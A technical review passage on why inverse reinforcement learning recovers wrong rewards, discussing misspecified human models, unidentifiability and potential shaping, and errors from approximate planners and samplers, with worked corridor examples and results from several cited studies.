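The second result concerns a learner that has the environment's transition probabilities slightly wrong. For nearly every sensible human model, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, and the same holds for a slightly wrong discount factor. In one example, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right or along either rightward diagonal. One reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward component. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal. Both average 1 when the agent tries to go right, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. If the signs are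 reversed for leftward moves, the two rewards have the same average for every action. Without slipping, however, they favor opposite directions. A learner that wrongly assumes the grid is slippery treats the two rewards as interchangeable.

These are worst-case theorems, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee. They rule out a general guarantee for unrestricted rewards but don't estimate how often large errors occur. The second reward in the grid is a very odd preference, and a learner that favours simple rewards might never return it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the candidate rewards or making the analysis probabilistic. Restricting the candidates could exclude the true reward.

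### Missing rewards and missing options

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied that risk with a seven-joint robot arm. In their opening example, a person wants the robot to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate rewards includes distance from the table. Keeping a probability for every candidate does not solve this, because the probabilities add up to 1 even if every candidate is wrong. The learner still picks out the most likely candidate without testing whether any of them is right.

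Their remedy is to infer β along with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. If the inferred β is low for every candidate reward, none of them explains the behaviour well, and the robot should learn less from it. An earlier version of the method, from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu and Bajcsy, 2018), reduced unintended learning in a user study where people pushed the robot's arm to correct it.

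A low β is a useful warning, but it does not identify the fault. Alice's learner also inferred a lot of noise, and in her case the true reward was among the candidates and the human model was wrong. The warning can also fail to appear. Bobu and colleagues point out that a rich set of rewards can often explain a single input fairly well even when the true reward is missing, and the small misfit then looks like ordinary noise. The robot would need many varied inputs to reveal that no candidate explains them all.

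A learner may also have the right candidate rewards but be wrong about the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

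Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The robot knew the value of the goal and had to infer the weights on lava and on time spent. A simulated person chose the best route from one list, but the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different one. Regret was the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong list. The researchers ran 24 trials for each type of mismatch, and the median regret was zero for every type.

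Mean regret differed much more. It was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, in trials where the person's list lacked the best route and the person's and the robot's lists each contained routes that the other did not. It was 0.23, with a maximum of 1.64, when the robot's list contained all of the person's routes plus some better ones. Severe failures occurred when the person's chosen route was the worst on the robot's list. The robot then inferred that the person wanted to spend a long time in lava, the opposite of what the person wanted.

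A false list can also help. If the person picks the best route of all and the robot wrongly believes they rejected extra alternatives, the robot learns more from the choice, and what it learns is correct. Freedman and colleagues prove that harm and benefit cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. Real oversights may not be so symmetrical. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava, and its regret was 0.67.

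### When a better model gives a better reward

Improving human models might seem pointless if every model is false and any falsehood could be disastrous. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) test whether this is so in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the human model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true parameters θ*.

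Hong and colleagues' first theorem is as pessimistic as Skalse and Abate's. It applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of demonstrations. However small a limit one sets on divergence from the assumed model in every state and for every reward, some demonstrator within that limit makes the squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a demonstrator who, only under the true reward, strongly favours tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data. The intervals are so narrow that the policy barely changes, but the observed actions become its most likely ones. They consider such a person unrealistic, since the bias has to favour the very actions that happened to be recorded.

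Their second theorem excludes such constructions by assuming that policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as a parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. If c measures the strength of this property, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(demonstrator ‖ assumed model)

With unlimited data, the learner picks θ̃, the candidate with the lowest loss, where loss measures how badly the assumed model predicts the demonstrator's actions. Log-concavity means that the loss at θ* is higher than at θ̃ by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². But the loss at θ* exceeds that of a perfect prediction by exactly the KL divergence, and θ̃ cannot do better than a perfect prediction, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times that divergence.

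The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so reducing the divergence a hundredfold lowers the limit on the error itself only tenfold. The bound can also be loose. In the corridor with the wrong noise level, the divergence is 0.052. If the candidate values for the meal run from 0 to 2, c is about 0.11, and the bound permits an error of 0.98, but the actual error is 0.19. A wider range of candidates makes c even smaller, because once the meal is worth so much that a Boltzmann demonstrator almost always picks it, raising its value further hardly changes the behaviour.

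Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is optimal when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also bound the divergence that results when a demonstrator misjudges the environment's transition probabilities. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount of 0.98, the formula multiplies the size of the misjudgement by 75,000. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what happens with realistic biases than the bounds are.

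The first experiments used three eight-by-four grids. The goal had a reward of 3, a nearer waypoint had a reward of 1, lava trapped the agent, and moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The learner inferred the goal's reward from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. One simulated demonstrator underestimated the chance of a move going astray, and another was short-sighted. As either bias grew, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence, and a small divergence never produced a large error.

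The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidates between 0 and 1. They repeated each inference on ten samples of 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged the power of the thrusters. Others were still learning the game, a case that most earlier work leaves out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that previous methods for modelling imperfect people assume a fixed policy. Small divergences again went with small errors in the reward.

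Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started the learner with a model of the human as a near-optimal player, then changed that model step by step towards the imitation policy. As the model became more like the real players, the learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately.

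Skalse and Abate object to the theory behind these experiments. Multiplying a reward by ten changes no decision, yet Hong and colleagues' measure places the result far from the original, while it places two tiny rewards with opposite signs close together. The theory also assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leaves log-concavity mostly unexamined. These criticisms have less force against the experiments, where the learner infers a single number with a plain meaning. But that restriction also excludes the pairs of rewards that cause trouble in Skalse and Abate's proofs. The two sets of results are compatible, because an imperfect human model may do only modest damage when the candidates form a narrow family that contains the truth. The experiments provide much less reassurance about a reward with thousands of free parameters.

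### Which errors belong to the human model

An error in the inferred reward is evidence against the human model only if the learner computed that model's predictions correctly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a similar distinction between behavioural misspecification, where the demonstrator does not follow the assumed decision rule, and statistical misspecification, where the functions that represent policies or values are too limited to match the real ones. Statistical misspecification can cause approximation error.

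Skalse and Abate's theorems meet this condition because they compare exact policies and involve no planner. Alice's problem, with only nine decisions, is small enough to solve exactly, so it does not show how much of the error in a large environment would come from the human model.

Inference in Freedman and colleagues' grids needed no planner either, because the robot only had to compare routes on a finite list. Freedman and colleagues used value iteration to turn the recovered rewards into policies. Hong and colleagues also used value iteration in their grids, and calculated how often the demonstrator visits each state instead of sampling it. Apart from errors caused by the spacing of the 64 candidates, the errors in those grids come from the false human model.

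The robot arm case is less clear. The probability of a person's movement depends on an integral over all the movements they could have made, and Bobu and colleagues had to derive approximations so that the robot could process corrections in close to real time. A poor approximation could also make the person's movements look unlikely and lower the inferred β.

In Lunar Lander, the learner's planner was a neural network trained for 600 episodes with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. Hong and colleagues describe the resulting policy as near-optimal and use it as the assumed human model, so their measure of model error also includes any error left by its training. The test with real players adds the error of the imitation policy. Better human models went with better inferred rewards in that test, but Hong and colleagues never varied the planner's quality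 on its own, so the results do not show how much of the remaining error came from the players' biases and how much from the network.

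## The view that the data cannot determine the reward

Even with a correct human model, an exact planner and unlimited demonstrations, the learner can recover the wrong reward, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which member of this feasible set is the true one. On this view, many failures would remain however much the human model, the planner or the sample improved.

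### What the feasible set contains

For an optimal demonstrator, the formula from Metelli and colleagues already describes the whole feasible set. The entropy model leaves a smaller set, because the demonstrator's hesitation shows how close two options are in value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains. Let π(a | s) be the demonstrator's policy, and choose any function v of the state. The reward

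r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over s′

produces that policy, and every reward that produces it has this form.

To see why this works, suppose v gives the value of the next state. Adding its discounted average to r(s, a) cancels the last term, so Qsoft(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s). The entropy rule then gives each action the probability exp([Qsoft(s, a) − v(s)] / α), which is π(a | s). These probabilities add to 1, so the value of state s is v(s), as supposed.

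Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The corridor has four cells with two actions each, so a reward function consists of eight numbers. The two action probabilities in a cell add up to 1, so the policy supplies only one number per cell. That leaves four free numbers, one value for each cell. If all four values are zero, the reward for an action is α times the logarithm of its probability. This reward restates the policy and describes a demonstrator that considers only its next step.

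The data constrain the reward even less in places the demonstrator never goes. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define the feasible set by requiring only that the demonstrator's policy earns the most reward from the start. They prove that whether a reward belongs to this set does not depend on which action it favours in states the demonstrator never reaches. Suppose the corridor has a side room off cell 2, and the demonstrator walks past it to reach the meal. The meal is worth 0.9 from cell 2, so the room is worth at most 0.9 from there. Two rewards within this limit can still disagree completely about what to do inside the room.

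### Shaping the meal out of the corridor

Potential shaping, which corresponds to the terms with v in the formula, is the best-known source of ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is zero once the episode ends, the totals for all paths from cell 0 change by −Φ(0), so their ranking stays the same.

Now let the potential be each cell's optimal value, which is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3. The step from cell 0 to cell 1 earned nothing before and still earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. The step into the meal earns 1 − 1 = 0. The snack earns 0.5 − 0.729 = −0.229.

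| Cell | Step right, true reward | Step right, shaped | Other step, true reward | Other step, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (snack) | −0.229 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 (meal) | 0 | 0 | −0.190 |

An optimal agent still walks to the meal, since that earns 0 and every alternative earns less. But because the shaped reward gives nothing for reaching the meal, anyone who read it as a list of preferences would conclude that the demonstrator is indifferent to the meal and dislikes the snack.

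Suppose we add a wall between cells 2 and 3, so that an agent stepping right from cell 2 stays where it is. The agent can no longer reach the meal and should take the snack. But under the shaped reward, stepping right in cell 2 still earns 0, so the agent walks to the wall and keeps stepping right forever. Its true score is 0, when it could have been 0.5.

This failure depends on how the learner stores the reward. Cao and colleagues describe a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, provided the reward depends on the state the agent lands in. If the learner stored the reward that way, each push against the wall would earn 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. The discounted total from cell 0 for pushing forever would be −0.729, so the agent would take the snack. The table instead stores one number per cell and action, and those numbers are based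 on the old corridor, where a step right from cell 2 led to cell 3.

### What the view predicts

If the data do not determine the reward, an algorithm started from different initial rewards should learn different rewards that fit the data equally well. These should lead to the same behaviour where the data were collected and different behaviour elsewhere, as the true and shaped rewards do once the wall goes up. More demonstrations from the same corridor should not make the learned rewards more similar.

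For one common algorithm, the prediction is exact. Suppose the learner assumes the entropy model, stores a separate reward for every cell and action, and improves the fit by plain gradient ascent. Shaping does not affect the fit, so the gradient has no component along any shaping direction, and any shaping in the initial reward remains at the end. Runs whose initial rewards differ in shaping keep that difference, while runs that all start from zero agree perfectly, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the data determined the reward. A penalty on large rewards can also produce agreement, by pulling every run towards the same member of the set of equivalent rewards.

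Rewards that explain the same demonstrations can disagree widely in other situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that, in a toy problem with two experts whose discount factors were unknown, about 40 per cent of the rewards that reproduced both experts' behaviour generalised poorly to new tasks.

### When the planner is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. Because every standard human model is false, the previous section suggested learning this from the data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always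 returns that policy. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no reward function.

The obvious reply is that such a planner is absurd, and that a learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

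- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that looks one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that picks the worst next step, with the second pair's reward multiplied by −1.

A preference for simplicity cannot determine even the sign of the reward. Someone who values the meal at 1 and the snack at 0.5 and always takes the best path walks to the meal, as does someone who values them at −1 and −0.5 and always takes the worst path. Turning one description into the other takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program's length. Observing the person in more environments does not help, because maximising a reward and minimising its negative produce the same behaviour in every environment.

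Some of the argument is less certain because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the right answer the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of human biases must be much longer than the absurd pairs. They offer this as a conjecture, and the result about signs does not depend on it.

The theorem allows any planner, so it does not rule out learning a few features of one. Steinhardt and Evans's second learner could infer that Alice gave extra weight to immediate costs because it already assumed that she was otherwise pursuing her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a plausible reward normative, and observation alone cannot supply them. They take the fact that people often agree about what others want as evidence that people share such assumptions.

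### What further evidence restores

If the planner is known, a second environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who have the same reward and follow the entropy model, but act in different environments or have different discount factors. Each policy gives one version of the formula for r, with its own unknown v. Setting the two versions equal gives one equation for every state and action, and only two unknowns for every state. If the environments differ enough, the solution determines the reward up to a constant. (The constant is harmless only if the task never ends, or if the agent goes on receiving it afterwards.)

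Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for "differ enough". The equations form a matrix with two columns per state, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. This condition held for all 100 pairs of random environments they tried, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held on a 100-cell grid where moves went astray at two different rates, and on the same grid with one rate and two discount factors.

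For two discount factors in an environment like the corridor, the test can be done with a drawing. In each cell the agent chooses between two destinations, and a line is drawn between them. Cell 0 links cell 1 to the end of the episode, cell 1 links cells 0 and 2, cell 2 links cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 links cell 2 to the end. These lines connect all the cells and the end of the episode, so two demonstrators with different discount factors would reveal the reward. On a circular track of six cells, where the agent steps one way or the other, the reward stays ambiguous because the lines join even cells only to even cells and odd cells only to odd cells.

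If the learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities, small errors can change the rank of the matrix used in the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing rank, to exceed a multiple of the estimation error. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiple is about 2.5.

A learner that can design environments can recover even more of the reward. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the learner can choose any transition probabilities, it recovers as much of the reward as is theoretically possible after a logarithmic number of experiments. However, few real demonstrators will agree to take part in such experiments.

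Some ambiguity remains however many demonstrators the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. A person's choices don't affect the weather, so they can't show how much that person likes sunshine. Restricting the candidate rewards can solve this. In a model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment let the learner recover the weights exactly. This works only if the true reward is such a sum, so the restriction removes the ambiguity but introduces a risk of misspecification.

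None of this distinguishes a maximiser from a minimiser. To tell them apart, the learner needs some tasks whose rewards it already knows. If it knows that the meal is good and sees the demonstrator walk to it, it can reject the planner that always picks the worst path. Shah and colleagues used known rewards in this way to train their learned planner. The method recovers the planner only to the extent that the demonstrator plans similarly on the known and unknown tasks.

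### Large state spaces and the search for one answer

In a large environment, even estimating the feasible set takes too much data. Lazzati and colleagues study large state spaces where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a modest number of known features. This structure makes ordinary reinforcement learning manageable, but the number of demonstrated actions needed to estimate the feasible set still grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

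A single action can change the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Suppose there are two states, and the reward is an unknown weight times a feature that equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the demonstrator takes the first action in both states, any positive weight fits. If it takes the first action in one state and the second in the other, only a weight of zero fits. A learner that has not seen the demonstrator act in that other state cannot tell which case applies.

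Their solution is to measure how compatible a proposed reward is with the demonstrations by the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the best total possible under that reward minus what the demonstrator earns under it. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the shortfall depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. In their example, a demonstrator eats a muffin (worth 1) and leaves a cake (0.99) and a bad soup (−1). A reward that slightly prefers the cake to the muffin has a shortfall of only 0.01, but so does a reward that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at −1 and the soup at 1. The shortfall depends only on how the muffin compares with the best option, so it cannot detect that the second reward has the cake and soup badly wrong.

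Lazzati and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a single reward close to the true one, even if it knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy perfectly. Two rewards are close if every policy earns nearly the same under both. Suppose the cake might be worth 0.99 or −1. The demonstrator eats the muffin either way, so the algorithm sees the same data and returns the same answer. Whatever value it gives the cake, it is wrong by at least 0.995 in one of the two cases. The earlier theorems about errors in the feasible set don't solve this problem, because they guarantee a nearby estimate for each possible true reward but provide no way to choose among the estimates.

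They add that a returned reward is safe to optimise in the same environment if every nearly optimal policy under it visits almost the same states and actions as the demonstrator. This condition is enough for imitation, but it does not establish whether the reward is safe to optimise in a new environment.

### Imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the feasible set to demonstrators who make mistakes. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far its total reward falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within that demonstrator's limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and the true reward stays in it as long as no demonstrator's true shortfall exceeds its limit. The limits replace a detailed human model. They are normative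 assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because setting them means assuming that people are nearly optimal, which rules out the minimiser.

Demonstrations can help recover the reward even when each demonstrator is good at only part of the task. Kim and colleagues built grids of 400 cells with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the recovered reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. A maximum entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

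A constant reward would score zero, the best possible result, on this measure, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards remain in the set, and that a solver may return one depending on how it breaks ties. They therefore choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse. Their method differs from maximum entropy in both the constraints and this selection rule, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. In a second experiment, a language model learned to score arithmetic tool calls. A constant reward would have ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one half the time. With five demonstrators, their method did so 75 per cent of the time, so the reward it learned was informative at least in this experiment.

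### When the choice within the set matters

Ambiguity in the reward does no harm if it does not affect optimal behaviour in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed demonstrators leads to optimal behaviour in a new environment if and only if observing another demonstrator there would not narrow the set of fitting rewards. They tested this on a grid with wind, where the reward is never identifiable. A preference for one wind direction does not change the optimal policy there, because the agent cannot control the wind. After four demonstrators in different winds, further ones added no information about the reward, and a recovered reward that differed from the true one still gave the optimal policy in a new wind.

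Ambiguity also cannot explain every error. If the planner is exact and the human model is right, every feasible reward is consistent with the demonstrations. So if a recovered reward predicts badly in states where the learner has plenty of data, the error must have another cause.

When ambiguity does cause harm, it is easy to mistake for poor training or a faulty human model. An engineer who saw the agent push against the wall and ignore the snack would probably suspect its training, but the agent is planning perfectly for a reward that gives 0 for pushing and −0.229 for the snack. Someone who read the reward instead might suspect the human model, since a strange dislike of snacks is just what a learner infers when it misreads a bias. A single demonstration in the walled corridor would correct both of them, because the demonstrator would take the snack, which would remove the shaped reward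 from the feasible set.

The planner can also determine which reward in the set the algorithm returns, as the three-step planner did when it led the learner to penalise the snack. Replacing that planner with an exact one might change the recovered reward, but this wouldn't show that the planner caused the error. With an exact planner, the result depends on the starting point or the tie-breaking rule, and either could lead to the same penalty.

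## The view that weak planning and sampling are to blame

A false human model or an ambiguous reward can make a learner infer the wrong reward even in a corridor of five cells. In a large environment, the learner also can no longer plan exactly, so it evaluates each candidate reward using a policy that the reward does not imply. If inference works in small environments and fails in large ones, the inner loop, where this planning happens, is an obvious possible cause.

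### How a planner's error enters the gradient

Take the path formula of the entropy model, P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z, and let the reward be a weighted sum of features, R(ξ) = w · f(ξ). The log-probability of a demonstrated path is w · f(ξ) − log Z. Its first term has the derivative f(ξ), the path's own feature counts. The derivative of log Z is the average of f over all paths, each weighted by its probability under the current reward. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

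gradient = f_dem − f_exact(w)

where f_dem is the demonstrator's average feature counts and f_exact(w) is the counts an exact planner predicts from the weights w. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove the corresponding result for stochastic environments and for rewards that are not weighted sums. At the true reward, if the human model is right and the data are unlimited, an exact planner behaves just as the demonstrator does. The gradient is then zero and learning stops.

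An approximate planner supplies different counts, f_approx(w), and the update becomes

f_dem − f_approx(w) = [f_dem − f_exact(w)] + [f_exact(w) − f_approx(w)]

At the true reward, the demonstrator's counts cancel against the exact planner's, leaving only the approximate planner's error, which moves the learner away from the true reward.

In the corridor, suppose the snack's worth is known to be 0.5 and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 9.6, choosing once at cell 0. The demonstrator reaches the meal in 90 per cent of runs, as exact planning predicts, but the learner's planner reaches it in only 10 per cent. The gradient for the meal's worth is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the learner's estimate of 1 is already correct. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises the estimate to 1.08, and it keeps rising until the approximate planner also reaches the meal 90 per cent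 of the time. If the planner always loses the same fraction of the meal's value when propagating it back to cell 0, this happens when the estimate reaches 2.69. The recovered reward then fits the demonstrations perfectly when checked with the same planner. An exact planner given this reward would walk up to 16 steps for the meal, although the correct reward justifies walking only seven.

Near the true reward, the offset is roughly the planner's error in the counts divided by how strongly the counts respond to the reward. Decisive demonstrators are therefore the harder case, because their predicted choices respond less to the reward. If the demonstrator chose the meal 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, a planner error of half a percentage point would shift the estimate of the meal's worth about four times as far.

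More demonstrations do not help, since they only make f_dem more precise, and more updates do not help either. *IGT-OMD* (2026), which concerns two-level optimisation in general, gives a simple case where the inner solution is always wrong by the same amount. The outer solution then settles at a fixed distance from the right answer, in proportion to that amount. Errors that vary at random around zero would mostly average out, so the main concern is systematic error. Convergence proofs often rule it out by assumption. For example, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the bias in the reward's gradient vanishes as the learned values approach the optimal ones.

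### Samples that miss the important paths

Importance sampling estimates the planner's counts from paths drawn from a distribution q that is easier to sample. In a longer corridor with the meal in cell 499, a demonstrator who values the meal enough will still reach it in 90 per cent of runs. If paths drawn from q step left or right at random, one in 500 ends at the meal and the rest end at the snack, so 82 per cent of batches of 100 paths contain no meal. In those batches the estimated meal count is zero whatever the meal is worth, and the gradient on the meal's weight is +0.9. In the other batches the estimated count is at most 1, so the gradient is no lower than −0.1. The gradient is therefore positive on average however high the weight already is, and the weight never settles.

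Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) reported a very similar problem in *Guided Cost Learning*, which learns costs (negative rewards). With small batches, they found that the objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice" unless they added demonstrations to the sampled paths. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) explains this addition as a remedy for the very high variance that arises when the sampling distribution q misses high-reward paths. Demonstrations are an easy source of such paths, but they cover only the good paths the demonstrator happened to take, so an equally good route that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the samples is still not counted.

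The correction weights matter too. Earlier researchers had suggested dropping them, and Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass whose true path distribution they knew. The learned distribution was close to the true one with the weights, but without them its spread was much too large, though the average path was about right. When they instead left the entropy bonus out of the policy's training, the spread fell to zero.

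Their robot experiments show that a policy can behave well even when the reward learned with it is poor. A robot arm learned from 30 human demonstrations to pour almonds into a cup at varying positions. The policy trained alongside the cost got 84.7 per cent of the almonds into cups at new positions. When the researchers instead used the learned cost to optimise a new policy for those positions, it got 34 per cent in. On an easier task, placing a dish in a rack, both policies succeeded every time.

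Finn and colleagues say the pouring cost is valid only locally because of the choice of sampling distribution, which supports the computational view. But they also suggest that the demonstrations covered only a small part of the task's variation, and that training on a new cup position supplied some of the missing information. If so, the failure was partly due to limited evidence. They note that for imitation, one can keep the policy and discard the cost.

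*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on the same method, still describes the normalising constant Z as the main computational challenge.

### Chains that stop too early

The clearest study of how a bad sampler affects a learned function comes from image modelling. An energy-based model gives an image x the probability exp(−U(x)) / Z, where the energy U is the output of a neural network. This is the same formula as the entropy model's, with energy in place of negative reward and an image in place of a path. Training also uses the same difference between an average over the data and an average over samples from the model.

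Those samples usually come from a Markov chain. It starts from an image of pure noise and changes the pixels a little at a time in the direction that lowers the energy, with some randomness added. The chain produces true samples from the model only after enough steps. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, trained networks with chains of 100 steps and got realistic images. When the chains ran longer, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic. The networks gave these images much lower energy, and so much higher probability, than they gave real photographs. Nijkamp and colleagues found the same defect in every earlier model of this kind that they examined.

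They also trained on simple two-dimensional distributions whose true density was known. The short chains again produced samples that matched the true distribution, but the learned density was wrong and sharply concentrated. Longer chains with properly tuned noise learned a density close to the true one. For images, this took about 20,000 steps per update when chains started from noise, or 500 when each chain resumed where an earlier one had stopped.

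With too little noise in the chain, the network adjusts the steepness of its energy so that a chain travels from noise to a realistic image in exactly the number of steps available. If it is given more steps, the slope becomes gentler in proportion, so the chain still never settles. The learned energy therefore describes a route for one particular sampler. The training signal does not reveal this, because the two averages balance after only a few updates whether or not the chains have converged. A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), accepts that the chains do not converge, discards the learned energy, and keeps the short-run sampler as the product.

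The goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to learn the energy itself. These experiments have no demonstrator, so a wrong human model can't cause the failure, and the two-dimensional cases leave little room for ambiguity. They therefore isolate the computational failure unusually well, but they don't show how often it is the main failure when the samples are paths through an environment.

### Tree search with few simulations

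Basic tree search estimates the value of an unexplored position by playing on at random. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that steps right from cell 0 and then moves at random earns an average discounted reward of 0.40, less than the snack's 0.5. A search that stops after a few simulations will therefore tend to take the snack under the true reward. If the learner holds the snack's value fixed, it has to raise the meal's to about 1.5 before random play makes the walk look better than the snack.

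Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used tree search as the sampler for simulated cars cooperating in traffic. Their sampling rule gives each action the search has explored a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. Unexplored actions have zero probability, however good they are. The recovered rewards performed about as well as a hand-tuned one, or better. This is encouraging, but the 50 demonstrations for each scenario came from the same planner, so any weakness in it was present on both sides of the comparison and could cancel out.

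### Policies that lag behind the reward

The most common approximation today is to train the policy only partially, alternating a small step on the reward with a small step on the policy. Zeng and colleagues point out that the policy used to predict the counts can stay far from the best policy for the current reward, and that the gradient then has the error derived above.

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, set out to measure the consequences. They built on GAIL, which alternates between training a neural network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's and training the learner with the discriminator's output as its reward. In the tasks, four simulated bodies (Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid) learned to move. The demonstrator was a policy trained on the true reward for 50 million steps, and the learner received 100 of its runs.

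In their settings, the learner updated the reward 2,441 times, with one policy update each time. This took about 50 million steps of experience, roughly as many as training the demonstrator. Training a policy to the demonstrator's standard after every reward update would have taken about 122 billion steps.

They then applied the retraining test, training a fresh policy on the final reward in the same environment. With plain alternation, the fresh policy scored below zero on Ant and stopped improving well short of the demonstrator on the other three bodies. Transfer did not cause the failure, because the environment had not changed.

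Sapora and colleagues made three main repairs:

- The discriminator trains on runs from all past policies, so that it does not forget what earlier policies did wrong.
- Five policies and five discriminators learn in parallel, and the reward is the discriminators' average, which gives useful feedback in more states.
- The learner occasionally discards its policy and starts again from scratch, often at first and less often as training goes on.

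Retraining then worked much better, though it was slow on Walker and Ant. To speed it up, they added a potential-shaping term, using an evolutionary search over 300 generations of 64 candidates each to find the term that made training fastest. Fresh policies trained with this term matched or beat the demonstrator on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, they scored thousands of points more than with plain alternation. Using the demonstrator's own value estimates as the shaping term helped on Ant but hindered learning on the other three. The evolved term also helped in altered environments, with changed body proportions or 5 per cent random actions.

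The most useful evidence about causes is a comparison of the recovered rewards with the true one, on the states the learner visited. These are the correlations with five parallel learners:

| Version | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| Plain alternation | 0.14 |
| with a larger reward network | −0.02 |
| with a penalty on large weights | 0.27 |
| with the store of past runs | 0.43 |
| with policy resets | 0.63 |
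| All repairs | 0.67 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.25 |

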